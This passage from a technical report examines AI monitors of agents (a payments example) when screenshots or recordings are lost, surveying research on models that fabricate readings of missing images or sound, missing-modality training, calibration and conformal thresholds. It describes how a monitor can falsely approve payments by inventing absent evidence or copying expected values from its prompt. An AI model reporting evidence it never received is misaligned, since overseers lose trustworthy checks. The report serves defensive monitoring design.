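| MicroVQA, 240 of 1,042 | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
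| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 514 of 2,000 | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, 428 of 1,730 | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

These counts conflict with the paper's claim that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, the images added 36.7 points to a score of 32.1%, and on MedXpertQA-MM the gain was also slightly larger than the score without images. The counts may come from different runs. Either way, the images clearly helped, and the researchers don't claim that models never use them.

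B-Clean also deletes questions that do require the image. MicroVQA has five options per question, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of such a benchmark even if every question required the image. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, and lucky guesses could explain much of that, although real models' guesses are probably not independent.

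The remaining questions also tend to be harder, because B-Clean keeps only those that every model failed without images. The scores of 15–23% on the cleaned MicroVQA are close to the 20% expected from guessing, but they don't show that the models made no use of the original images. Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean may miss some compromised questions and that its scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. On two of the three benchmarks, the second- and third-placed models swapped places after cleaning.

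### Models released later in 2026

Newer models still rarely point out a missing image. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 1,116 laboratory science questions and tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models acknowledged the missing evidence in 2,888 of 31,248 responses (9.2%). Average accuracy fell 14.5 points, from about 35.5% to 21.0%. The models kept about 59% of their original score, although the researchers had tried to exclude questions answerable from the text alone.

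Han and colleagues used a stricter criterion than the Stanford study, so their 9.2% doesn't mean that models have become worse since then. They counted a response only if it cited the missing evidence and withheld a concrete answer, whereas the Stanford study counted any expression of uncertainty. They also instructed the model to read "the question and images carefully" and to return a final answer in a fixed format, which discourages abstention. The rates varied widely between models, so an operator should test the specific model its monitor uses.

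Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, removed one of these problems in three of their four tasks by never mentioning the withheld input in the prompt. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, whether the available evidence was enough and what they would answer if the withheld input were added. They then added it and compared the models' new answers with the predicted ones.

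In one task, the models had to name a film's genres from only its plot summary or only its poster. Supplying the missing input changed the answer in 70.1% of cases in the median setting. On every task, the models' median predicted rate of change was below 10%. The actual rate was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of 80 settings across all tasks, models and conditions. The researchers call it a "silent sufficiency failure" when a model reports its evidence as sufficient but changes its answer after receiving the rest.

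The film result probably exaggerates the problem, since adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change and the new answer isn't necessarily better. The prompt also told the models that repeating their current answer was normal if the other input would add nothing. Removing that hint for two models raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%. When models reported insufficient evidence, they were often right, but they reported it too rarely. An operator should take such a warning from a monitor seriously, but shouldn't assume the evidence is sufficient when there is no warning.

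### Silent clips and black frames

Evidence on missing sound is older and covers weaker models. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) built MMA-Bench from short videos in which a visible object makes the sound, such as a ringing church bell. They replaced the audio of 658 clips with silence and asked models which class best described the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still chose the class of the removed sound 46.6% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so 59.2%  of the time.

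The models were answering from the picture. A viewer can reasonably guess that a swinging bell was ringing, and the prompt offered a list of sound classes to choose from. But the clip the models received was silent, so the accurate answer was that there was no sound. A "correct" answer in this test is a correct guess about a recording the model did not have.

The researchers also kept the sound and replaced every frame with black. When asked what the video showed, three of the four models still scored highly by inferring the object from its sound. The fourth, PandaGPT, produced incoherent output. When asked about the sound, most models did much worse than they had with the original frames, so their apparent ability to identify sounds had depended partly on the images. VideoLLaMA2 was the only model that improved, and the gain was slight.

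In *AVRT*, Araujo, Bhati and colleagues (2026) trained a model based on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to reason about sound and vision together, then tested it with silent audio or blank video. The paper includes a more encouraging example, in which the model answers a question about two men at a table. With only the video, it discussed what it could see and made up no sounds. With only the audio, it described rustling pages and a mention of a crossword, and didn't invent anyone's clothes or position.

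But both times the model chose the wrong answer, "The man in purple is reading the newspaper." With only the audio, it couldn't have known what colour anyone was wearing. Its reasoning used only the sound, but its answer included a visual detail from the list of options, and nothing in the published excerpts shows that it noticed the video was blank.

A single question can't show how often this happens, and Araujo and colleagues warn that the behaviour may depend on the prompt. Their larger test measured only accuracy, which fell from 56.3% with both inputs to 45.8% with video alone and 41.9% with audio alone.

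### What the harness should tell the monitor

A fluent description doesn't prove that an image arrived, so the harness has to check. It should check the final request to the model, because the harness itself can drop an image after capture. It can then write the presence mask into the prompt in plain words, for example "Screenshot: not delivered. Call recording: delivered, 130 seconds." This text must come from the result of the check. A fixed line saying that a screenshot is attached would be false whenever the screenshot was lost, like the false attachment count in the Stanford study.

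Suppose the harness drops the screenshot of the €4,800 payment to the paper supplier, but the monitor's prompt still includes the instruction "Check that the amount on the attached screen matches the approved order of €4,800." A model that invents the missing screen will probably take the amount from its prompt and report a match. This is an inference from the Stanford results, but it suggests that a made-up reading could be more dangerous in a monitor than in a benchmark, because the monitor's prompt contains the answer that would approve the payment.

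An accurate note from the harness should help, but no study described here measured whether such a note stops a monitor from giving false approvals. It is safer to enforce the rule in ordinary software as well, so that if the screenshot's bit in the mask is 0, the harness rejects any approval that depends on the screenshot, whatever the monitor writes.

The operator could also keep the expected values out of the prompt. The monitor would copy the amount and account number from the screenshot, and a simple program would compare them with the order and the account on file. An invented account number would almost never match. This doesn't work as well for the phone call, because the monitor answers only yes or no, and an invented "yes" looks like a real one. The monitor could instead quote the supplier's words and give their position in the recording, so a person or a second program can find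 them.

Before using a monitor, the operator can run it on the same payments with and without each input. Asadi and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses it, because one output isn't enough to tell whether a model relied on its image. If the monitor approves as many new-account payments without the call recordings as with them, its approvals are not evidence that any supplier confirmed the new account.

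A delivery check misses black screenshots and silent recordings because they still count as delivered. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models treated 57.3–75.0% of blank or unrelated images as valid evidence when answering. Adding a separate program that compares the image with the question before releasing an answer reduced the rate to about 6–7% in the best versions.

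The hardest wrong image to notice is one of the same kind as the correct image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to refuse blank and unrelated images. This eliminated false answers on blank images, but the models also began to refuse some valid ones. Most of the remaining errors were on images from the same field as the correct one. In the payments office, such an image would be a sharp, complete screenshot of another supplier's invoice. To catch it, the harness has to record which payment each screenshot belongs to.

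## How much accuracy can be kept when a whole channel is gone?

A presence mask can show that the screenshot is missing, but the monitor still has to judge the payment from the remaining inputs. Training models for this situation is called missing-modality learning. Almost all the evidence on it comes from models that classify fixed examples, such as video clips or patients' records, not from monitors.

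A model can lose accuracy for two reasons when a channel disappears. The channel may have contained information that no other input did, as the call recording does for a payment into a new account. The model may also use the remaining channels badly because it was trained with all of them present. Better training can teach it to use the remaining channels well, but can't recover the lost information.

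### Five ways to train for a missing channel

The survey *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 315 papers. Of these, 75.5% try to recover the missing information in some form, and the rest make predictions without it. To see how the main methods work, suppose an operator trains a monitor on past payments, each with a screenshot, a call recording, a log and a label giving the correct verdict.

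The operator can drop channels at random during training. At each step, the software removes the recording from some payments and the screenshot from others, often replacing them with zeros. The model still has to predict the label, so it learns not to depend on any single channel. This may cause some loss of accuracy on complete inputs. Lin and colleagues trained several leading sentiment models with random gaps and found that they mostly did worse on complete clips than their original papers had reported. However, they also re-ran every model with a common set of audio and video features, which could explain some of the difference.

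Another method is to reconstruct the missing channel. During training, the operator hides an available channel, and a second model learns to produce it from the others. In use, the second model's output replaces the missing channel, and the classifier runs as usual. Some systems copy data from similar examples, while others generate it with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. Many systems reconstruct features, the internal numbers a classifier computes from a picture or sound, rather than the picture or sound itself.

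A shared representation avoids filling the gap. A separate encoder turns each channel into a vector (a list of numbers), and training pulls the vectors for the same payment close together. The classifier can then work with the average of whichever vectors it has:

E(x) = (1/|M′|) · Σ E_m(x_m), summed over the channels m in M′,

where M′ is the set of channels present and E_m is the encoder for channel m. The average has the same length whether it combines three vectors or two. However, this training favours what the channels have in common, and an account number that appears only on the screen has no counterpart in the phone call. Wu and colleagues also note that methods of this kind work well only with two or three channels.

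In distillation, a "teacher" model receives every channel and a "student" model receives only some of them. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose two past payments have identical screenshots and logs, but in the recordings the supplier confirmed one account and denied the other. The teacher receives the recordings and gives the first payment a 99% chance of being correct and the second a 1% chance. Without the recordings, the student can't tell the payments apart, so the best it can learn is the average, 50%. Most distillation methods also need complete training data, because the teacher must receive every channel.

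Finally, the operator can specify which channels are present. Many current models use attention, which gives each piece of input a weight and adds up the results. An attention mask sets the weight of an absent channel to zero, so the filler in its place doesn't affect the output. Other methods add a short learned prompt for each pattern of missing channels. Wu and colleagues describe one that trains only about 1% of the model's parameters.

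*On Robustness in Multimodal Learning* (McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) helped establish how to measure accuracy when channels are missing. It tested each model on many combinations of channels and reported both its average and its worst score. One dataset was AudioSet, where a model names the sounds in a video from its audio, pictures and title. When the title was removed, a model trained on all three channels kept 84.8% of its score with one form of pretraining and 74.3% with another.

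They also proposed a form of distillation in which one model is both teacher and student, and combined it with averaging the weights of two versions of the model. On AudioSet, this raised the worst-case score, averaged over all training set-ups, from 13.8 to 22.8 out of 100. But nearly all of the gain came from tests with channels that had been absent from the labelled training data. When the model lost a channel it had trained on, the worst-case score rose only from 23.6 to 24.1 and the average score from 31.2 to 31.3. The advertised improvement of 1.5 to 4 times is therefore weak evidence that the method would help a monitor that loses its screenshots.

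### Why reconstruction adds no evidence

*OMG-Agent* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs missing channels in three steps. A language model writes a plan of what the missing channel should contain, a search program fetches similar examples from a database, and a diffusion model generates the channel from the plan and the examples. On CMU-MOSI, a set of 2,199 video clips with sentiment labels, the system beat the best earlier method by 2.6 points with 70% of the channels missing.

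The result is useful, but it doesn't mean that the system recovered lost evidence. Dai and colleagues don't discuss this point, though it follows from their design. Let X be the observed channels, L the true label, D the database and ξ the random noise that the system uses. The reconstruction is

Ŷ = g(X, D, ξ).

The database is fixed in advance, and the noise has nothing to do with the case at hand. So for a given X, the reconstruction is equally likely to come out one way or another whatever the true label is: P(Ŷ | X, L) = P(Ŷ | X). Bayes' rule then gives

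P(L | X, Ŷ) = P(L | X).

Someone who already has X and uses it fully learns nothing more about the label from Ŷ.

Suppose suppliers confirmed the new account in 97 of 100 similar cases. Given the invoice and the log, a good generator would produce a call in which the supplier confirms the account 97% of the time. It would do the same for a fraudulent request with an identical-looking invoice and log, so a monitor that relied on the generated calls would approve 97% of those frauds. Generating many calls and averaging the verdicts would only reproduce the 97% rate that the operator already knew. A single generated call is worse, because it makes this general rate sound like a definite "yes" from this supplier.

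Reconstructing a missing channel can raise accuracy because real classifiers don't use the remaining channels perfectly. A classifier trained only on complete inputs may behave unpredictably when the missing channel is filled with zeros, and a plausible substitute gives it an input similar to those it was trained on. The generator may also have learned relationships between the channels that the classifier hasn't. But the generator and classifier together can't be more accurate than the best possible model that uses only the remaining channels.

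This argument doesn't hold if the database contains evidence about the case itself, such as an earlier call with the same supplier. The harness should give the monitor that call as an old recording, labeled with its date, and not blend it into a new one.

A reconstructed screenshot can be worse for a monitor than no screenshot. Suppose the screenshot of the €4,800 payment is lost and a generator rebuilds it from the log. The rebuilt screenshot will probably show €4,800 because the log does, even if the agent actually typed €8,400. The monitor will then find that the two match, but the match is not evidence that the log is correct, because the screenshot was built from it.

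The presence mask should therefore keep a 0 for any reconstructed channel, so the harness treats it as missing. The operator should also keep reconstructed pictures out of the audit record, where a person could easily mistake them for real ones.

### When training on more channels backfires

It seems natural to train a monitor on every available channel and accept some loss when one fails. But Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, found that such a model can end up worse than one that never had the extra channel. They tested nine model designs on three yes/no tasks, which makes 27 settings:

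- *Hateful Memes*: does a picture with a caption express hate?
- *SNLI-VE*: does a picture support a statement?
- *IU-XRay*: a medical task with chest X-rays and text.

In each setting, they trained one model on text and images and another on text alone. They then tested the first model with and without the images. None of its training examples lacked an image. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs, for five of the 27 settings. "Cross-attention" and "concatenation" are two ways of combining the channels, and BLIP-2 is a vision-language model.

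| Task and design | Trained and tested on both | Trained on both, tested without images | Trained and tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE, cross-attention | 86.64 | 66.35 | 81.85 |
| SNLI-VE, BLIP-2 | 81.72 | 70.64 | 77.51 |
| Hateful Memes, cross-attention | 68.82 | 57.63 | 68.41 |
| Hateful Memes, concatenation | 69.46 | 68.96 | 68.99 |
| IU-XRay, concatenation | 86.41 | 80.70 | 81.94 |

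In all 27 settings, the text-only model scored higher than the multimodal model with its images removed. Removing the images lowered the multimodal model's score by 4.74 points on average, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. Across the full set of published scores, the text-only models averaged just 1.43 points below the multimodal models with images, and this gap is the part of the loss due to missing information. The other 3.31 points, about 70% of the average loss, came from how the multimodal models had learned to use the text, so better training could in principle avoid them.

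The shortfall against the text-only model varied widely around the average. It was less than one point in 11 settings, and sometimes smaller than the variation between runs, but it averaged 6.9 points on SNLI-VE. SNLI-VE has a known flaw in that the wording of a statement can give away the answer, but Sui and colleagues report the same pattern on other datasets without this flaw.

They compared the weights of the two models layer by layer to find out where the damage arises. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and singular value decomposition finds the input directions that the matrix amplifies most. They measured the average angle between these directions in the multimodal model and those in its text-only counterpart. Larger angles in the layers that combine text and images correlated with larger losses (0.91, after adjusting for differences between model families). In the setting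 with the 20-point loss, the angle was about 16° in one of these layers and about 2° in the final classifier.

Repairing the rotated directions is a better test of whether they cause the loss than a correlation is. In the worst setting, turning the directions in a single layer back towards those of the text-only model raised the score without images from 66.35 to 74.41 and lowered the score with images by only 0.11. Changing that layer therefore affects the loss, at least for this design. The same kind of repair barely helped BLIP-2.

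Ordinary training did better on inputs without images. Retraining the model on examples with and without images raised its score without them to 79.92, but lowered its score on complete inputs by 0.94 points. The text-only model, which the one-layer repair needs as a reference anyway, scored 81.85. An operator who has already trained such a model could keep it and switch to it when the mask shows that the screenshot is missing. With three channels, though, there are seven possible combinations, so a full set of specialised models soon takes a lot of compute to train and a lot of space to store.

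### Elaborate methods against a simple mask

If training on incomplete examples already helps this much, what do more complicated methods add? *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) rebuilt 19 published methods and compared them with a plain baseline, which has one encoder per channel and a transformer (a standard attention-based network) that combines the results. An attention mask hides missing channels. The nine datasets had between 2,199 and 488,131 examples and up to 23 channels. Every method used the same encoders, and the researchers tuned each method.

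No method reliably beat the baseline. The strongest competitor, Coupled Mamba, had a 30% probability of being more than one percentage point better than the baseline and a 67% probability of being practically equal to it. Many other methods were probably worse than the baseline. The baseline had only a 53% probability of clearly beating the best single channel, against a 41% probability of the reverse. When one channel is about as accurate as all of them combined, a model has little accuracy to lose if one of the others fails.

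These comparisons varied the amount of missing data only for three methods on one medical dataset, which contains laboratory values, chest X-rays and heart recordings from 10,345 cases. All three, including one that reconstructs missing channels with a diffusion model, performed about as well as the baseline at every missing rate. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, the diffusion method took 203 seconds per round of training and reached an AUROC of 0.617, while the baseline took 14.6 seconds and reached 0.655. Both scores are closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect (1.0), so even a better method may not score much higher on this dataset.

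The comparison may also favour the baseline a little, because the researchers started tuning the other methods from settings that suited the baseline. Even so, anyone who wants to use a more elaborate method in a monitor needs to show that it beats the baseline, because earlier claims of superiority often rest on weak tests. Of the papers Rheude and colleagues checked, none reported statistical significance and only 21% gave error bars.

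In one case, a published method lost its lead over the baseline after the researchers tuned both consistently and kept the speakers in the training and test data separate. An operator could make the same mistake by including invoices from the same suppliers in both sets, because the monitor could then recognise a familiar supplier instead of checking the payment.

### How the test protocol changes the score

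MissMAC-Bench, the sentiment and emotion benchmark by Lin and colleagues, shows how much results depend on how testers remove channels. It covers 27 methods and requires each model to use the same weights whether the missing channels are fixed or random. When the missing channels vary from clip to clip, testers can set the amount of loss in two ways.

The first is a missing rate for the whole dataset. With N clips, U channels and k_i channels missing from clip i, it is

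MR = Σ k_i / (N · U).

Every clip must keep at least one channel, so with three channels the missing rate can't exceed two thirds, which the benchmark rounds to 0.7. The second measure is a missing probability, which applies to each channel of each clip separately. At its highest setting, every clip loses at least one channel, but many keep two.

The F1 scores of one model, ALMT, for telling positive from negative clips in CMU-MOSI show the difference. BERT and the larger DeBERTa are the language models that processed the words.

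| Channels available | With BERT | With DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Text, audio and video | 84.8 | 89.3 |
| Text only | 85.2 | 89.5 |
| Audio and video only | 42.3 | 35.3 |
| Random, highest missing rate | 61.9 | 55.7 |
| Random, highest missing probability | 68.7 | 66.8 |

ALMT would seem perfectly robust in a test that removed only audio and video, but useless in one that removed the text. Without text, ALMT and three other methods all scored exactly 42.3, which suggests that each method gave the same answer for every clip.

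The random scores fall in between, probably because they mostly reflect how often the text was kept. If each clip keeps one channel at random, about a third keep their text. An average under random loss can therefore hide a total failure, so an operator should test each pattern of missing channels separately.

The stronger language model did better with text and worse without it. This could matter for monitors, which often rely on large language models, although a model's dependence on text when other channels are absent differs from its preference for text when channels disagree. The loss is sometimes less severe. On CMU-MOSEI, a larger collection of clips, the method P-RMF scored 85.5 with all channels and 73.8 without text.

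Lin and colleagues also forbid training that assumes a particular pattern of loss, because a model trained at the test's missing rate has an unfair advantage. This makes sense for comparing methods, but an operator has a different aim and may know from fault records that the call recorder fails far more often than the screen capture. Training on that pattern would then be sensible, as long as the tests also cover rarer failures.

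All of these tests remove whole channels. Lin and colleagues leave partial loss, where a channel arrives with words, seconds of sound or parts of a picture missing, to future work. They expect whole-channel loss to be harder to handle, which is plausible for sentiment analysis, but partial loss may be more dangerous for a monitor. If a recording breaks off after 40 seconds, just before the supplier says "but that isn't our account", the presence mask still contains a 1 for audio and the monitor has no obvious reason to hold the payment.

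### From sentiment and medicine to agents' actions

The methods should work for monitors, but the percentages probably won't carry over. A speaker's words, voice and face often express the same feeling, so one channel can partly replace another. The channels in the payments office record different information, so the log can't show what the agent typed into the form, and the screen can't show what the supplier said on the phone.

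Medical data are a somewhat closer match, because an X-ray and a blood test also measure different things. But a medical classifier makes one prediction from a fixed record, while a monitor follows an agent whose behaviour may change when the agent loses the same input. The monitor can also often wait and request the input again. The experiments with random loss remove channels regardless of the correct answer, whereas a fraudster may cut off a recording because it would expose the fraud.

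A monitor's overall accuracy can stay high without its inputs, so the operator should report results separately for each check and each presence mask. The operator should also compare the monitor with a model trained only on the remaining channels. If that model does better, the monitor needs more training on incomplete inputs. If both do badly, the missing channel probably held information the decision requires, and the monitor has to obtain it or leave the payment undecided.

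Neither MissMAC-Bench nor the study by Sui and colleagues covers the largest current models, and Wu and colleagues found no missing-channel benchmark designed for multimodal language models. These models can accept almost any combination of inputs without special training, but the tests with absent images showed that they may not detect what is missing.

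## How should the monitor's confidence change when inputs are lost?

When a monitor loses a useful input, its confidence should fall by an amount that reflects how much the decision depended on that input. A monitor that stays 99% confident after the call recording disappears will approve payments it should have passed to a person, while one whose confidence drops sharply whenever anything is missing will hold up routine payments that never depended on the recording. The evidence again comes from classifiers and question-answering models, not from monitors of agents.

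### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b of the N answers fall into bin b. Suppose a monitor judges 100 payments. It is 95% confident about 60 of them and right about 57, so this bin has no gap. It is 85% confident about the other 40, which lack recordings, and right about only 28, a gap of 15 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. This looks small, but all of the error comes from the payments without recordings, so the operator should calculate the ECE separately for each presence mask.

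A low ECE doesn't prove that the confidence is useful. If 95% of payments are correct, a monitor that approves every payment with 95% confidence has an ECE of zero but catches none of the bad ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about photographs of food. Its stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in all 19 image conditions. On clean photographs it was right 99% of the time, so the ECE was low. On the darkest ones, its accuracy fell to 22% while its stated confidence stayed at 87%.

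Under moderate damage, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words were a better warning sign than its stated confidence. With strong glare, a correct answer had a higher word probability than a wrong one in 91% of pairs, compared with 69% for stated confidence. In the darkest photographs, word probability ranked the correct answer higher in 62% of pairs. These values are rough because each condition had 100 photographs, but an operator can't rely on a small model's confidence to reveal a badly damaged screenshot.

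### Should confidence fall every time?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, proposed that a model's confidence should never rise when it loses a channel. They found that three existing methods often broke this rule. Their remedy is a training penalty,

max(0, Conf(fewer channels) − Conf(more channels)),

which is zero unless confidence rises after a channel disappears.

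A monitor should be less confident on average when it loses an input, but not in every case. Suppose the screenshot and log alone make a payment 90% likely to be correct. In nine out of ten such cases, the recording contains a clear confirmation and raises this to 98%. In the tenth, the supplier sounds confused, and the probability that the payment is correct drops to 18%. The monitor's average confidence in its verdict is therefore 96.4% with the recordings and 90% without them. But in the tenth case, losing the recording takes the monitor from 82% confidence that the payment is wrong to 90% confidence that it is right, so its confidence rises even though it is still perfectly calibrated.

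The penalty would discourage this correct behaviour. It may still help models that are badly overconfident on single channels, and Ma and colleagues report that it improved calibration and accuracy. When testing a monitor, though, it is better to check whether its confidence matches its accuracy on each mask.

### Vision-language models without their images

In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in models that normally receive images but had only text. They first asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, 4,500 questions about pictures. They then replaced each picture with a detailed written description, and finally with a picture that an image generator made from that description.

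| Supplied with the question | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 88.3% | 0.088 |
| Written description | 72.3% | 0.254 |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 |

If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 97% with the picture and 98% with the description, so it did not fall even though accuracy dropped by 16 points.

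The picture was generated from the description, so it can't contain any evidence about the original that the description lacked. Yet it restored 12 of the 16 lost points, so most of the loss must come from how LLaVA uses text rather than from details that the description left out.

Without a picture, a vision-language model can be less accurate and less well calibrated than the language model it is built on. Kim and colleagues compared LLaVA with its underlying language model, Vicuna-1.5-7B, on text-only exam questions from the benchmarks MMLU and ARC. Vicuna answered 53.9% correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20, while LLaVA answered 39.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.42. The gap in ECE depends on how confidence is measured. With semantic entropy, which is based on how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, ECE was 0.07 for Vicuna and 0.12 for LLaVA.

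A newer pair of models did much better. Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.034 and its vision-language version 0.078, with accuracies of 83.4% and 81.0%. The vision-language version had also gone through instruction training, which can affect calibration, so images may not explain the whole difference. A current model may not have a problem as large as LLaVA's, and an operator can easily measure its calibration error.

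Kim and colleagues built the Latent Imagination Module (LIM), a small network that reads the text and produces vectors to replace the ones an image would have supplied. They left LLaVA unchanged and trained only the module, on 2,000 questions from the training portions of MMLU and ARC. The training rewarded correct answers, not resemblance to a real picture. On the test questions, the ECE fell from 0.420 to 0.037 and accuracy rose from 39.8% to 62.2%. On eight text benchmarks outside the module's training data, the average ECE fell from 0.384 to 0.125.

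Imagined pictures probably don't explain these gains. LLaVA with LIM beat Vicuna by eight points, so the module probably also taught LLaVA how to handle multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues filled the image slots with zeros, random vectors and blank pictures instead. These substitutes worked much less well, but they hadn't gone through the same training. The results on 2,017 science questions with pictures raise the same doubt. LLaVA scored 54.5% with the real pictures and 56.8% when LIM's vectors replaced every picture. The ECE was 0.305 with the pictures, 0.377 without them and 0.094 with LIM.

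A much simpler method, temperature scaling, achieved most of the improvement in calibration. It divides a model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. Kim and colleagues chose the constant on 500 text-only questions and cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.095, with no change in accuracy. The constant has to be chosen on cases like the ones it will correct. When Ferdous chose one on clean photographs and applied it to the darkest photographs, the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. A monitor could therefore use a separate constant for each presence mask. If it uses LIM, the mask should still contain a 0 for the screenshot, as it should for any reconstructed channel.

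### From confidence to a set of possible verdicts

Temperature scaling improves confidence scores but offers no guarantee. Conformal prediction uses labelled past cases to turn any model's confidence scores into a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction, which keeps these cases separate from the training data.

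Suppose the operator has 100 past payments with known correct verdicts and wants 90% coverage, so the permitted error rate α is 0.1. The operator runs the monitor on each payment and computes a score,

s = 1 − (probability the monitor gave to the correct verdict).

A high score means that the monitor was badly wrong. The operator sorts the n = 100 scores and takes the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91

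as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new payment, the prediction set contains every verdict whose score would be no higher than this threshold.

If the 91st smallest score is 0.70, a verdict needs a probability of at least 30% to enter the set. A payment that the monitor rates 85% safe and 15% unsafe gets the set {safe}. One that it rates 60% safe and 40% unsafe gets {safe, unsafe}, so the monitor abstains. If the score were 0.35 instead, a verdict would need at least 65%, and the second payment's set would be empty. The harness should treat an empty set as undecided too.

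The method works because, if the new payment comes from the same source as the other 100, its score is equally likely to have any of the 101 possible ranks. The probability that it is among the 91 smallest is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%. This is true even if the monitor's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor monitor still gets 90% coverage, but its sets will often contain both verdicts.

It needs at least nine cases to give a finite threshold. With eight, the formula gives ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) sets the threshold to infinity when this happens, so every label enters every set. With nine cases, the threshold is the highest score.

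The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of coverage between sets of n cases as α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 100 cases, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, so an operator could easily end up with 87% coverage. CURA's alarm threshold has a stronger kind of guarantee, which holds with 95% confidence for the particular runs used to set it, but it covers only false alarms.

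### Why one threshold fails when channels come and go

A method can have high average coverage and still always be wrong about one group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the prediction sets always contain the true label for 90% of people and never for the other 10%, which gives 90% coverage. In the payments office, that 10% could be the payments without recordings.

*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) showed that the average coverage guarantee still holds when software fills gaps in the data with estimates, whatever caused the gaps. But losing an important input increases the uncertainty, while the threshold stays the same for every mask (pattern of missing inputs). In simulations with ten inputs, coverage for the worst of the 1,023 masks stayed below the 90% target even with large samples.

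The loss can be substantial. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) tested models that predict a number, using intervals as prediction sets and a coverage target of 95%. One dataset contains Swiss rental listings with tabular data, text and photographs. Another, IMDB-WIKI, contains photographs of people with text and tabular data.

| Dataset and channels lost | Coverage, threshold from complete inputs | Coverage, threshold for this mask | Change in interval width |
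|---|---|---|---|
| Rents, photographs lost | 86.6% | 94.2% | +41% |
| Rents, photographs and text lost | 79.0% | 94.6% | +71% |
| IMDB-WIKI, text lost | 95.0% | 95.0% | +1% |
| IMDB-WIKI, photographs and text lost | 75.8% | 95.3% | +125% |

Losing the text from IMDB-WIKI made almost no difference, and the separate threshold left the intervals almost unchanged. In the same case, a single threshold for all incomplete inputs reached 99.8% coverage, but its intervals were twice as wide as necessary. Separate thresholds therefore widen the intervals mainly where the lost channel mattered, which is how a monitor's confidence should behave.

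The widths also depend on how the models handled missing inputs. Azizi trained them on complete inputs, then replaced lost channels with zeros without signaling to the models that anything was missing. Models trained on incomplete inputs might need less widening.

### How MCCF adds up evidence

Moayedikia's method, Modality-Conditioned Conformal Fusion (MCCF), makes the presence mask part of both the model and the thresholds. The model practises with randomly removed channels. For each channel that is present, a small network produces an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each label. With K labels and evidence e_k for label k,

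S = K + Σ_k e_k, p_k = (e_k + 1)/S, u = K/S.

Here p_k is the probability of label k, and u is the vacuity, which measures how little evidence there is. A missing channel contributes no evidence. If no channel contributes any, all labels are equally likely and the vacuity is 1.

MCCF combines two channels A and B by adding their evidence, plus a product that rewards agreement:

e_k = e_k^A + e_k^B + (e_k^A · e_k^B)/K.

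In an example with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the text gives evidence (8, 0), which favours "safe" with a vacuity of 2/10 = 0.20. The table shows the results for three versions of the image.

| Image evidence | Combined evidence | Probability of "safe" | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: (0, 0) | (8, 0) | 90% | 0.20 |
| Agrees: (4, 0) | (28, 0) | 97% | 0.07 |
| Contradicts: (0, 4) | (8, 4) | 64% | 0.14 |

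The contradictory image alone has a vacuity of 0.33. Combining it with the text gives 0.14, lower than for either channel alone. A monitor whose text and image contradict each other is therefore *less* uncertain, as measured by vacuity, than one that never received the image.

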